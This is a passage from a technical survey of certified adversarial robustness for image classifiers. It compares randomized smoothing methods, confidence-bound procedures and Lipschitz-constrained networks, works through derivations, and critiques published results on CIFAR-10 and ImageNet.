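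On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the betting method needed an average of 531 votes to decide whether an image was robust at radius 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues. When Voráček retrained the network and repeated the experiment, the averages were 2,206 and 4,150. The betting method still needed fewer votes, but the size of the saving depends heavily on the network, because images whose true radius is close to the target need many more votes.

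### Bounding the runner-up as well

The two-class radius also needs an upper bound on p_B, but the runner-up class is unknown. Delattre and colleagues (2025) start from the standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction. It gives each of the c classes an interval with error rate α/c, so that all c intervals hold at once with probability at least 1 − α. On ImageNet, each interval then has an error rate of one in a million.

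The class-partitioning method needs fewer confidence intervals than one per class. It uses the small sample to rank the classes, then gives the top class and the second class a bucket each and puts the remaining classes in a shared bucket. While the shared bucket has more votes than the second class, the method repeatedly moves the most-voted class in it to a separate bucket. The large sample then supplies a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for every other bucket, each with error rate α divided by the number of buckets. An upper bound on the shared bucket's total probability also holds for every class inside it. On ImageNet there were typically three to five buckets, compared with a thousand classes.

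In Delattre and colleagues' experiments, Bonferroni intervals did better than the one-class form when heavy noise spread the votes over many classes, and worse when there was little noise. Class partitioning came close to the better of the two in both cases and did better than both at noise levels in between.

The same paper calls it an error to split α in half, as Voráček does, with α/2 for the top class and α/2 for the runner-up, but this split is enough for a certificate. The paper's counterexample shows that, without the full correction, the probability that at least one class's interval fails can exceed α, but a certificate doesn't need every interval to hold. Once the small sample has fixed the top class, the true runner-up is one particular class, and its upper bound fails with probability at most α/2. The rival with the most votes has at least as many votes as the true runner-up,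 so its upper bound is at least as high. Using that bound is therefore safe even if the rival is the wrong class. Voráček makes this argument in an appendix.

The dispute makes little difference in the running example. The table assumes a thousand classes and 10,000 copies, of which 9,000 get label A and 600 get label B.

| Radius formula | Error rate per interval | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
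| One-class | α | 0.614 |
| Two-class, Bonferroni | α/1000 | 0.665 |
| Two-class, three buckets | α/3 | 0.678 |
| Two-class, split in half | α/2 | 0.679 |

Switching to the two-class formula matters more than how we divide α. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, Voráček found an average certified radius of 0.50 with the one-class formula and 0.61 with the two-class formula.

The 2023 paper by Delattre and colleagues on the trade-off between Lipschitz constant, variance and margin reports a much larger difference. For a subset of ImageNet images at σ = 0.5, with 10,000 samples, it gives 1.28 for the two-class radius and 0.59 for the one-class radius. These figures can't both be right, because the two-class radius is the average of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and −σΦ⁻¹(p_B), and with 10,000 samples the second term can't exceed 3.20σ, or 1.60. If the one-class radius averages 0.59, the two-class radius can average at most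 1.10. Other rows of the table are further off, including a radius of 5.89 at σ = 0.25, where the maximum is 0.80. The two-class formula helps more when noise is high, as the paper argues, but the table isn't good evidence of how much it helps.

### Less variable votes

A hard vote has variance p(1 − p), the most that an output with average p can have. A soft output with the same average can vary less, and then fewer samples pin the average down. How much it varies depends on how quickly it changes with the input. For a differentiable h with Lipschitz constant L, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality says that

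Var h(x + σZ) ≤ σ²·E‖∇h(x + σZ)‖² ≤ σ²L².

The proof splits the heating time σ² in two, as in the earlier derivation with the isoperimetric function I. It heats h for the first part to get g, squares g instead of applying I to it, and heats the result for the remaining time. As the first part shrinks from σ² to 0, the value at x rises from p(x)² to E[h(x + σZ)²], so the total increase is the variance of h(x + σZ). The rate of increase is the average of ‖∇g‖², which is at most the average of ‖∇h‖² because heating averages gradients. The variance is therefore at most σ² E[‖∇h(x + σZ)‖²], with equality when h is linear.

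Delattre and colleagues cite the inequality as their reason for wanting base classifiers with small Lipschitz constants, but the bound σ²L² is rarely informative. The variance of an output between 0 and 1 is never above 1/4, so the bound improves on this limit only if σL is below 1/2. In the 2025 paper, they estimate a local Lipschitz constant of 19 for a ResNet-110 trained with noise of 0.5. At σ = 0.5, that value of L would give a variance bound of about 90.

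It is more useful to measure the variance. Clopper–Pearson intervals work only for yes-or-no votes, so Delattre and colleagues use the empirical Bernstein inequality. If S is the sample variance of n outputs between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − α the true average is no more than

√(2S·ln(2/α)/n) + 7·ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

away from the sample average on the side we want to bound. With 10,000 samples and an average of 0.9, hard votes have S = 0.09 and the lower bound is 0.887, slightly worse than Clopper–Pearson's 0.890. If the outputs are soft and have a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 0.894.

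The second term of the Bernstein bound remains even when the outputs don't vary. It limits the radius to 2.92σ for 10,000 samples and 3.57σ for 100,000, so when votes are nearly unanimous, the maximum radius is smaller with Bernstein than with Clopper–Pearson.

### The LVM-RS procedure

How soft the outputs are depends on the map that turns the network's raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1. Hard votes produce the largest margins but can magnify small fluctuations, since rounding a score that varies slightly around one half to 0 or 1 raises its variance to 1/4. Softmax, the usual map to probabilities, gives outputs that vary less but shrinks the margins. Sparsemax, which returns the vector of probabilities nearest to the raw scores, lies in between. Dividing the raw scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax or sparsemax makes the outputs softer or harder.

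Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Randomized Smoothing (LVM-RS) chooses the map and temperature separately for each image. On a small sample, it tries the three maps with 50 temperatures from 0.01 to 50 and keeps the combination with the largest radius after the Bernstein correction. It then uses that combination to certify the image on a large sample.

Delattre and colleagues applied LVM-RS to a classifier by Carlini and colleagues, which removes the noise with a diffusion model before labelling the image. They compared LVM-RS with hard votes and Clopper–Pearson intervals on the same classifier. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with the best of three noise levels at each radius.

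| Dataset and radius | Hard votes | LVM-RS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 86.72 | 88.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 74.41 | 76.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 29.91 | 32.35 |
| ImageNet, 1 | 51.55 | 53.85 |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 36.04 | 36.04 |
| ImageNet, 2 | 25.53 | 27.43 |

The gains are larger at a fixed high noise level. With σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 33.08% to 43.19%, although σ = 0.5 gives better results at that radius with either method.

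### Does choosing the map keep the guarantee valid?

The algorithm nearly accounts for sampling error. It chooses the map on the small sample, which is independent of the large one, so the Bernstein bound holds for that map as it would for any other. However, the algorithm gives every class the full α, and the radius depends on both a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for its rival, so the total error rate can reach about 2α. Fixing the top class on the small sample and using α/2 for each bound would correct this with almost no loss. The printed algorithm also subtracts the correction from every class, while the paper's text correctly adds it for the rivals.

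The more serious problem is that the map depends on the input, as the noise does in Hong and Hong's method. At x + δ, the procedure may pick a different map and therefore define a different smoothed classifier. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, and state the guarantee only for the classifier selected at x.

Suppose that a two-class classifier gives A a score of 0.52 on 65% of the noisy copies and 0.034 on the other 35%. A wins the hard vote with p_A = 0.65, but its average score is only 0.35, so B wins with 0.65 if we average the scores. At σ = 0.5, both smoothed classifiers have a radius of 0.193 before any correction for sampling, but they give opposite labels. A tiny change in the input, or random noise in the small sample, can change which one has the larger corrected radius. If we return the label with the larger corrected radius, two runs on the same image could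 therefore return A and B, each with a valid certificate for the smoothed classifier that produced it.

Cohen and colleagues' procedure and class partitioning don't have this problem. Both use a small sample to choose which probabilities to bound, but the smoothed classifier stays the same at every input. LVM-RS can change the map and temperature from one input to the next, so its figures are not certified accuracies of the procedure an attacker would face. Choosing one map and temperature on separate images and using them for every input would restore the guarantee, but would probably lose some of the gain.

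If a system adapts to each input, its certificate must cover the adaptation. Dual smoothing's certificate, for example, covers its choice of noise level. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of differential privacy to certify several noisy steps in a row, where each step may depend on the results of earlier ones.

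## What is gained when the base classifier is itself Lipschitz?

The worst case for the 1/σ bound is a base classifier that jumps from one label to another at a flat boundary. If a soft classifier's outputs change gradually instead, its smoothed version changes more slowly and can be certified for a larger radius. The gain is substantial only if the outputs change over a distance comparable to σ, the standard deviation of the noise.

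### A ramp instead of a jump

Let h be a soft output with values between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant L. Its smoothed probability p averages shifted copies of h, so p is L-Lipschitz too. Smoothing alone, whatever the base classifier, gives the constant 1/(σ√(2π)). In their 2023 paper on the trade-off between Lipschitz constant, variance and margin, Delattre and colleagues combine the two facts and prove that p has a Lipschitz constant of at most

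L·erf(1/(2√2·Lσ)).

Here erf is the error function: erf(a/√2) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number lies between −a and a.

The proof pairs each noise vector Z with its mirror image Z′, as in the argument that halved the constant for p. Write s = Z·u. The two noisy copies are 2σ|s| apart, so their outputs differ by at most 2Lσ|s|, and never by more than 1. With a = 1/(2Lσ), this gives

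slope of p along u ≤ E[|s|·min(1, |s|/a)] / (2σ).

For |s| ≤ a the minimum is |s|/a, and integration by parts gives (P(|s| ≤ a) − 2aφ(a))/a for that part of the expectation. The part with |s| > a contributes 2φ(a). The φ terms cancel, leaving P(|s| ≤ a)/(2σa), which equals L·P(|s| ≤ a).

The base classifier that reaches this bound is a clipped ramp. Its output is 0 up to some point, rises with slope L over a distance of 1/L, and then stays at 1. If x is at the middle of the ramp, the slope of p at x is L times the share of noisy copies of x that land on the ramp, because h is flat everywhere else.

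For L = 2 and σ = 0.2, the ramp extends 1.25 noise standard deviations to each side of its middle, and 79% of the noisy copies fall on it. The combined constant is 1.58, compared with 2 from the base classifier alone and 1.99 from smoothing alone. When σ is very small, nearly all copies fall on the ramp and the bound approaches L. When Lσ is large, the ramp is so narrow relative to the noise that it acts like a jump, and the bound approaches 1/(σ√(2π)).

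The combination helps most when the two separate bounds are equal, which happens at σ = 1/(L√(2π)), or about 0.4/L. The combined constant is then 21% below either of them, which makes a linear radius 27% larger. The example with L = 2 and σ = 0.2 is almost exactly this case.

Delattre and colleagues also bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole smoothed vector of class probabilities by L·erf(1/(2Lσ)). The example they use to show that this is tight isn't a vector of probabilities, because its first entry climbs to √2 while the others stay at zero. The bound is still tight for probabilities, since two classes with outputs g and 1 − g reach it when g is a ramp from 0 to 1 with slope L/√2.

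### The test on CIFAR-10

Delattre and colleagues tested the vector bound on a network by Wang and Manchester that has a Lipschitz constant of at most 5 by design. The network was trained on images with noise of 0.4. They replaced each vector of raw scores with the nearest vector of non-negative numbers that sum to 3. Dividing by 3 would turn these into ordinary class probabilities with a constant of 5/3. They set σ = 0.34, where the network's constant and the smoothing bound are both 5, so the combined bound is 3.95. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with 10,000 noisy copies per image for the two smoothed rows.

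| Lipschitz constant from | Radius 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network alone | 40.00 | 33.57 | 27.18 | 24.59 | 13.65 | 9.15 |
| Smoothing alone | 47.90 | 31.99 | 28.17 | 27.86 | 6.42 | 0.00 |
| Both | 52.56 | 46.17 | 39.09 | 35.08 | 21.90 | 13.53 |

At radius 0.25, the combination certified 39.09% of images, compared with 27.18% for the deterministic bound and 28.17% for smoothing. Certifying an image took 0.9 seconds with noise and 0.004 seconds without.

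All three rows divide a margin by √2 times a Lipschitz constant. In the smoothing row the margin can't exceed 3, so no radius can exceed 0.42, which is why the row ends at zero. The usual smoothing certificate instead works on the probit scale, and can reach 1.08 with the same noise and 10,000 unanimous votes. The experiment therefore shows that the combination improves on a linear certificate, but doesn't show whether it would beat Cohen and colleagues' procedure on this network.

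The two smoothed rows are also hard to reconcile. If they differed only in the constant, every radius in the last row would be 1.27 times the corresponding radius in the row above. Accuracy at radius 0.25 in the last row would then equal accuracy at 0.197 for smoothing alone, which can't be higher than the 31.99% at 0.19, but the table lists 39.09%. Either the two procedures differed in some other way or some of the figures are wrong, and the better bound probably accounts for only part of the eleven-point gain.

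On the linear scale, using the base classifier's Lipschitz constant gains little for confident predictions. With L = 2, σ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, the combined constant gives a one-class radius of 0.254, slightly below the ordinary radius σΦ⁻¹(p) = 0.256, which uses no information about the base classifier. At p = 0.7, the combined constant gives the larger radius, 0.127 compared with 0.105. To improve on the ordinary radius at high confidence, we have to account for the base classifier's smoothness on the probit scale.

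### Smoothness counts as extra noise

Suppose that the probit score of the base output, Φ⁻¹(h), is K-Lipschitz. In the maximum-principle proof of the 1/σ bound, the largest squared slope of the probit score is at most 1/(t + 1/y₀) at time t if it starts at y₀. That proof had to allow for an infinite start, but here y₀ is at most K². At time t = σ² the squared slope is then at most 1/(σ² + 1/K²), so the smoothed probit score has Lipschitz constant

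1/√(σ² + 1/K²).

A base output with Lipschitz constant K has the same effect as an extra round of noise with standard deviation 1/K, and the variances of the two rounds add. The Lipschitz constant after smoothing approaches 1/σ as K grows without limit, and approaches K as σ shrinks to zero.

The base classifier h(x) = Φ(Kx₁) attains the bound. It is the step function at x₁ = 0 smoothed with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/K, so smoothing it again with standard deviation σ gives Φ(x₁/√(σ² + 1/K²)). The probit of this function is linear in x₁, and its slope equals the Lipschitz constant in the bound. Therefore, no smaller constant holds for every base classifier with the same K.

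For K = 2 and σ = 0.5, the two noise levels are equal and combine to 0.707. At p = 0.9, the one-class radius is 0.707 × 1.28 = 0.906 instead of 0.641. If the runner-up's output also has K = 2, the two-class radius in the running example rises from 0.709 to 1.00. With σ fixed at 0.5, the gain shrinks quickly as K grows, to 12% at K = 4 and 2% at K = 10.

The constant doesn't seem to have appeared in the literature on certified robustness, but its ingredients have been in print for years. Recall the inequality I(p)² ≥ σ²‖∇p‖² + (E[I(h)])² from *On gradient bounds for the heat kernel on the Heisenberg group*, where I(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The chain rule turns the assumption on h into ‖∇h‖ ≤ K·I(h). Averaging gives ‖∇p‖ ≤ K·E[I(h)], and substituting this into the inequality gives

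I(p)² ≥ (σ² + 1/K²)·‖∇p‖²,

which is the combined constant again, without the maximum principle and its technicalities.

*Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* states the case of infinite K for a related flow and credits it to Bakry and Ledoux. It also notes that functions of the form Φ(a·x + b) stay linear on the probit scale under the flow, which generalizes the check above. The theorem in *Entropy and heat kernel bounds on a Ricci flow background* comes closest to the full statement. Changing its starting time from zero to 1/K² gives the combined constant, though only for closed spaces.

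One can get a known K by applying Φ to each raw score of a network whose scores have a known Lipschitz constant. The outputs then won't sum to 1, but the lemma doesn't require them to, and the two-class radius still applies. With two classes, softmax also works: if the difference between the two raw scores is L-Lipschitz, K is at most 0.63L for the resulting probabilities.

### A majority vote forfeits the better constant

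A hard output jumps between 0 and 1 even if the underlying network's scores vary slowly with the input, so L and K are both infinite and the combined bounds reduce to those of smoothing alone. Cohen and colleagues' procedure counts hard votes, so a Lipschitz base network can enlarge the radius only by raising p_A.

When the base classifier is Lipschitz, we can certify a larger radius from the same average output. For example, take h(x) = Φ(2x₁), σ = 0.5 and an input 0.906 from the decision boundary. The average output is p = 0.9, which gives an ordinary radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.641. The combined radius, which also uses the fact that h is Lipschitz, is 0.906, the exact distance to the boundary. But counting hard votes gives the same radius without using that fact, since 96.5% of the noisy copies fall on the right side and σΦ⁻¹(0.965) is also 0.906. Here the better Lipschitz constant only makes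 up for the lower p that results from averaging soft outputs.

In other cases the soft average certifies more. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, class A's probit score is 2x₁ to the right of the boundary but never falls below −0.01 on the left. At x₁ = 0, half the noisy copies are classified as A, so a hard vote certifies nothing. The average output is 0.62, because the outputs on the left stay close to 0.5 while many on the right are well above it. The combined constant then gives a radius of 0.22. Soft outputs with a small Lipschitz constant also vary less between noisy copies, which helps when p has to be estimated.

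### When only the slope of the output is known

Some soft classifiers have a finite L but no finite K. Sparsemax, for example, often returns a probability of exactly 0, where Φ⁻¹ is minus infinity. For such outputs, Delattre and colleagues (2025) look for the steepest slope p can have, given L and the value of p.

The answer is again a clipped ramp, now shifted so that its average equals p. Measure positions from x along u, and let the ramp begin at s₀ and end at s₀ + 1/L. Then

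p = 1 − L·∫ Φ(s/σ) ds, taken from s₀ to s₀ + 1/L,

fixes s₀, and the slope of p is at most

L·(Φ((s₀ + 1/L)/σ) − Φ(s₀/σ)).

Dividing this by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) bounds the slope of the probit score. In Theorem 2, they take the largest such bound over a ball of radius ρ around x as the local Lipschitz constant there.

They prove the theorem by averaging out the noise perpendicular to u and then applying Pontryagin's maximum principle, a tool from optimal control. The exchange argument is enough, though. Let k be the ramp and g any other one-dimensional output with the same average and a slope of at most L. Before the ramp starts, k is 0, so k − g can't be positive. After the ramp ends, k is 1, so k − g can't be negative. In between, k climbs at least as fast as g, so k − g never decreases. It therefore changes sign only once, at some point c, and

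(k(s) − g(s))·(s − c) ≥ 0

for every s. Averaging over the noise shows that g can't have a steeper slope than k, just as it did for half-spaces.

The argument also gives a simpler radius than the theorem suggests. The same ramp is the worst case at every point on the attacker's path, so adding up the slopes along the path keeps the bound tight. The one-class radius is therefore the distance from x to the middle of the ramp, where the smoothed ramp equals one half. For L = 2, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the ramp lies between 0.417 and 0.917 from x, so the radius is 0.667.

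A clipped ramp is a step function smoothed with uniform noise of width 1/L and standard deviation 0.29/L. This explains why knowing L adds less than knowing K. The table compares one-class radii at σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, where the ordinary radius is 0.641.

| Constant | Radius if h has this L | Radius if Φ⁻¹(h) has this K |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.647 | 0.716 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.906 |
| 1 | 0.743 | 1.433 |

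The assumptions behind the columns aren't equally strong, since K = 2 already implies that h has a slope of at most 0.8. The columns also hold p fixed, which favors the smaller constants, because a network that changes slowly needs a larger change in input to become confident and so tends to have a lower p.

### The two-class formula

To use the runner-up's probability as well, let C_A and C_B be the local constants of the two probit scores. By the argument that gave R, the prediction is safe up to

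(G_A − G_B)/(C_A + C_B).

Delattre and colleagues instead give the radius as ½(G_A/C_A − G_B/C_B). This is the average of the distance at which the top class's score could reach zero and the distance at which the rival's could. The two formulas agree if the constants are equal or if both scores could reach zero at the same distance. Otherwise, their radius can be too small or too large.

In the running example with C_A = 2 and C_B = 1, the printed formula gives a radius of 1.10, which is too large. The direct formula gives 0.95. At a distance of 1.10, the top class's score could have fallen to about −0.9 and the rival's risen to about −0.5, so the label could have changed. The difference between the formulas is negligible when the two outputs share the same L. For example, both give 0.85 with L = 0.8 and σ = 0.5.

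### Estimated constants are not certificates

Both combined bounds need an upper limit on L or K that holds at every point the noisy input can reach. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is one such limit. Delattre and colleagues compared these products with the steepest slopes they could find near CIFAR-10 images, for an ordinary ResNet-110 and for LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant.

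| Noise in training | LiResNet, estimate | LiResNet, product | ResNet-110, estimate | ResNet-110, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 37 | 235 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.12 | 11 | 13 | 27 | 1.03 × 10¹² |
| 0.25 | 7.9 | 9 | 25 | 3.19 × 10¹² |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 | 19 | 9.71 × 10⁹ |
| 1 | – | – | 3.8 | 1.32 × 10¹¹ |

Training with noise lowered the estimates for both networks. For the ResNet-110 trained at 0.5, the product is about half a billion times the estimate. The product would be accurate only if the direction each layer stretches most were also the one the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens in a deep network. In a randomly initialised linear network with 110 layers, Delattre and colleagues found a product of about 260,000, while the true constant was numerically zero.

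The estimates come from gradient ascent, which searches for the steepest slope within 0.15 of an image. The search can underestimate that slope but can't overestimate it, so any error makes the radius too large.

Even a perfect search would leave a second gap. Theorem 2 assumes that L holds over the whole input space, because p averages the outputs of noisy copies. Delattre and colleagues used σ = 0.12 in their experiment, so the noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image is about 6.7 long. Almost none of the copies lie within 0.15 of the image, so a slope measured there is weak evidence about the outputs that p averages.

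They also set ρ = 0, so they computed the local constant at x and ignored the rest of the attacker's path. This matters less when the top class has a clear majority, because the ramp's limit on the probit slope is lowest at p = 1/2 and an attack moves p in that direction.

The Lipschitz-adjusted radii in the paper are therefore not certificates, and Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that local estimates "cannot be directly used for certification".

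For LiResNet, a global Lipschitz constant would have given a real certificate with most of the gain from the estimate. If the network's outputs have a global constant of 6, as the product in the table indicates, the one-class radius grows by 8% at σ = 0.12 and p = 0.9, whereas the estimate of 4.8 would have given 12%. For the ResNet-110, a constant of ten billion adds nothing to the ordinary radius.

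Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid upper bound for the network only if the value used for each layer is itself a valid upper bound. Delattre and colleagues computed these constants by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's weights until its growth settles. Brau and colleagues warn that this method approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. They recommend Gram iteration, which works on the weight matrix itself and approaches the true value from above.

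Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, show how to use an estimate of the Lipschitz constant L without presenting it as a bound. Their system rejects suspicious inputs instead of certifying labels. An attacker with a small budget can't push an image far past the decision boundary, so the margin at the new label must be small, with an upper limit proportional to L. If L is valid globally, rejecting every input whose margin is below that limit catches every successful attack within the budget.

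For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues use a local estimate instead, and count an attack as certified only if the estimate is at least as large as the proof requires for that attack. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack in the test, but only 62–82% of these rejections met the condition. One of the detectors also rejected 93.6% of unperturbed images at a budget of 0.5. Adversarial training of the network reduced this to 32.2%.

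## How does smoothing compare with a network built to be Lipschitz?

Smoothing gets its Lipschitz constant from noise, whereas a Lipschitz network has constrained layers, so a bound on its constant is known in advance. Brau and colleagues point out that in both cases the certified radius is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant.

| | Lipschitz network | Gaussian smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each class | Raw output of the network | Probit score Φ⁻¹(p) |
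| Lipschitz constant | L for the whole score vector | 1/σ for each score |
| Certified radius | Margin/(√2·L) | Margin/(2/σ) |
| Work per certificate | One run of the network | Thousands of runs on noisy copies |
| Guarantee | Deterministic | Wrong with probability at most α |

The factors √2 and 2 differ because one constant limits changes in the score vector as a whole and the other limits changes in each score separately. Brau and colleagues' general theorem gives both. If we measure changes in the scores by the ℓp norm (the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of their absolute values), the factor is 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Ordinary vector length is the case p = q = 2, which gives √2. A separate limit on each score is the case p = ∞ and q = 1, which gives 2.

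The last layer of a Lipschitz network can often be used to get a bound smaller than √2. Suppose that this layer is linear, with a weight vector w for each class, and that everything before it is 1-Lipschitz. The difference between the scores of classes A and B then changes by at most ‖w_A − w_B‖ per unit of distance. For weight vectors of length 1, this bound is √2 if they are perpendicular and smaller if they point in similar directions. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a last-layer bound of this kind for its network, BRONet.

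### Building the constant into the layers

The Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their constants. For a linear layer Wx + b, the constant is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are 1-Lipschitz. So if every W has a spectral norm of at most 1, the network is 1-Lipschitz, however deep it is.

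The simplest way to make each linear layer 1-Lipschitz is to divide its weight matrix W by the spectral norm of W. But the rescaled matrix preserves the length of vectors only in the direction that W stretches most, and it shrinks all others. After many such layers, most differences between images nearly vanish, and so do the margins. An orthogonal matrix, for which WᵀW = I, preserves the length of every vector, so most recent designs use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers. ReLU also loses information about distance, since it maps both −1 and −2 to 0. Many Lipschitz networks replace it with MaxMin, which sorts pairs of numbers and so only rearranges them.

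Designers can impose orthogonality in three places. The first Lipschitz networks of this type added a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss, which brings W close to an orthogonal matrix but rarely all the way. BRONet instead computes W from a freely trained matrix V with more rows than columns:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so it preserves the vector's length for any V with independent columns. For a convolution, BRONet applies the formula separately at each frequency after a Fourier transform.

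*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds orthogonality into the optimiser. It starts from an orthogonal matrix X, and each training step replaces X with X·exp(A), for a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. This condition makes exp(A) orthogonal. Computing exp(A) exactly is slow, so the method uses only the first few terms of its series (I + A + A²/2 for small steps). Once per epoch (one pass through the training data), it replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

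LipNeXt has no ordinary convolutions either. It mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some channels by one position, and it mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. Their proof shows that the entries must sum to ±1 and their squares to 1, but 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also satisfy both conditions. On an image three pixels wide, that kernel preserves length when the edges wrap around. The theorem is correct if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high for a kernel of width k. On an image that large, a kernel with more than one nonzero entry can be shifted over a copy of itself until the only nonzero entries that overlap are its first and its last. Length preservation requires the products of overlapping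 entries to sum to zero, but the product of these two entries isn't zero.

The training loss also matters, because a known Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself produce large margins. Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network can't achieve a large margin on every image, and their loss gives less weight to images whose margin is already large. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, their loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with the usual cross-entropy loss to 0.284.

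### Attention and noise

Smoothing works with any base classifier, while a Lipschitz network cannot use some of the most successful components. The main one is attention, the central operation in transformers. Attention replaces each token (for images, a small patch) with a weighted average of all tokens, with weights that depend on products of pairs of tokens. Suppose a layer has three tokens, the single numbers 0, a and −a, and all its weight matrices equal 1. As the first token moves away from 0, the layer's output for that token changes at a rate of (1 + 2a²)/3. This rate is 67 for a = 10 and grows without limit as a increases, so attention is not Lipschitz.

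Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs, and several groups have modified attention to make the constant smaller. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothed classifiers, however, routinely use standard transformers. Sun and colleagues smoothed one with 87 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and another with 305 million on ImageNet.

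The base classifier must still recognise noisy images, which most pretrained networks do badly. Carlini and colleagues solved this in 2022 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise first. They set the model to match σ, subtract the noise it estimates in a single step and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model and the classifier together form the base classifier, so the same certificate applies.

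The denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the estimated noise. As σ grows, the denoised image moves away from the images the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, therefore search for noise that is especially likely to cause an error after denoising, and train the classifier on it. They report higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than earlier denoising methods. The certificate stays valid because they change only the training.

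Chen and colleagues use the diffusion model itself as the classifier. It estimates how likely a noisy copy would be if the image belonged to each class, and Bayes' rule converts these estimates into class probabilities. The original diffusion classifier accepted only noise-free images, so they had to derive new likelihood bounds for noisy ones. They also certified the original classifier directly from its own Lipschitz constant, but the certified radius can't exceed 0.39 and averaged only 0.156. Removing the unnecessary factor of 2 from the √(2/π) term, as described earlier, would raise the limit to about 0.75 and the average to about 0.30.

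### What a certificate costs

Sun and colleagues took 14 seconds on a single graphics card to certify one CIFAR-10 image by denoised smoothing, using 10,000 noisy copies. Lai and colleagues list 1.6 seconds for a small Lipschitz network to process the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-100 test set. Their caption mentions both seconds and minutes, but even 1.6 minutes would be about a hundredth of a second per image. Smoothing is also slower when it returns a label without a certificate, because it still has to take a vote over noisy copies, and Zhang and colleagues consider it too slow for real-time use for this reason.

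*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness (2026)* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation. It treats the network as linear near the input to approximate the distribution of scores for noisy copies, and reports nearly ten times faster certification. A network is only approximately linear over the range of the noise, so the guarantee depends on how the method accounts for the approximation error.

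Hu and colleagues argue that a false-certificate rate of even 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. An attacker who can submit thousands of inputs might indeed wait for such an error. They add that a lower rate would require many more noisy copies, but doubling the number of copies n is enough to lower the rate α from one in a thousand to one in a million while keeping the ceiling σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) the same. The thousands of runs that smoothing already needs are a stronger objection than the remaining chance of a false certificate.

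Denoised smoothing can combine a diffusion model and a classifier that others have already trained, whereas a Lipschitz network needs its own training. On eight H100 processors, one training pass through ImageNet took 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million parameters and 17.8 minutes for LipNeXt with 2 billion. LipNeXt is relatively fast for its size because it avoids Fourier transforms and works with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Hu and colleagues found that LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network, occasionally produced numbers too large for stable training in that format.

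### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, while papers on smoothing usually use multiples of 0.25. A radius of 36/255 allows an attacker to change 1,296 coordinates by one brightness level each. The next table gives certified accuracy in percent, and "generated images" means extra training images produced by a diffusion model.

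| Model | Radius 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | 81.6 | 70.6 | – | 57.2 | 42.5 | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | – | 58.8 | 43.3 | – | – |
| BRONet, 68 million, generated images | 87.2 | 78.3 | – | 67.4 | 54.5 | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | – | 68.6 | 55.8 | – | – |
| Smoothed diffusion classifier (Chen and colleagues) | 91.2 | – | 82.2 | – | – | 70.7 | 54.5 |

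We can compare the two methods even though they were evaluated at different radii, because certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows. The smoothed diffusion classifier therefore has a certified accuracy of at least 82.2% at radius 0.14 and at least 70.7% at 0.28 and 0.42. The best LipNeXt reaches 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at those radii, so smoothing is ahead at all three, although LipNeXt is slightly more accurate on unperturbed images.

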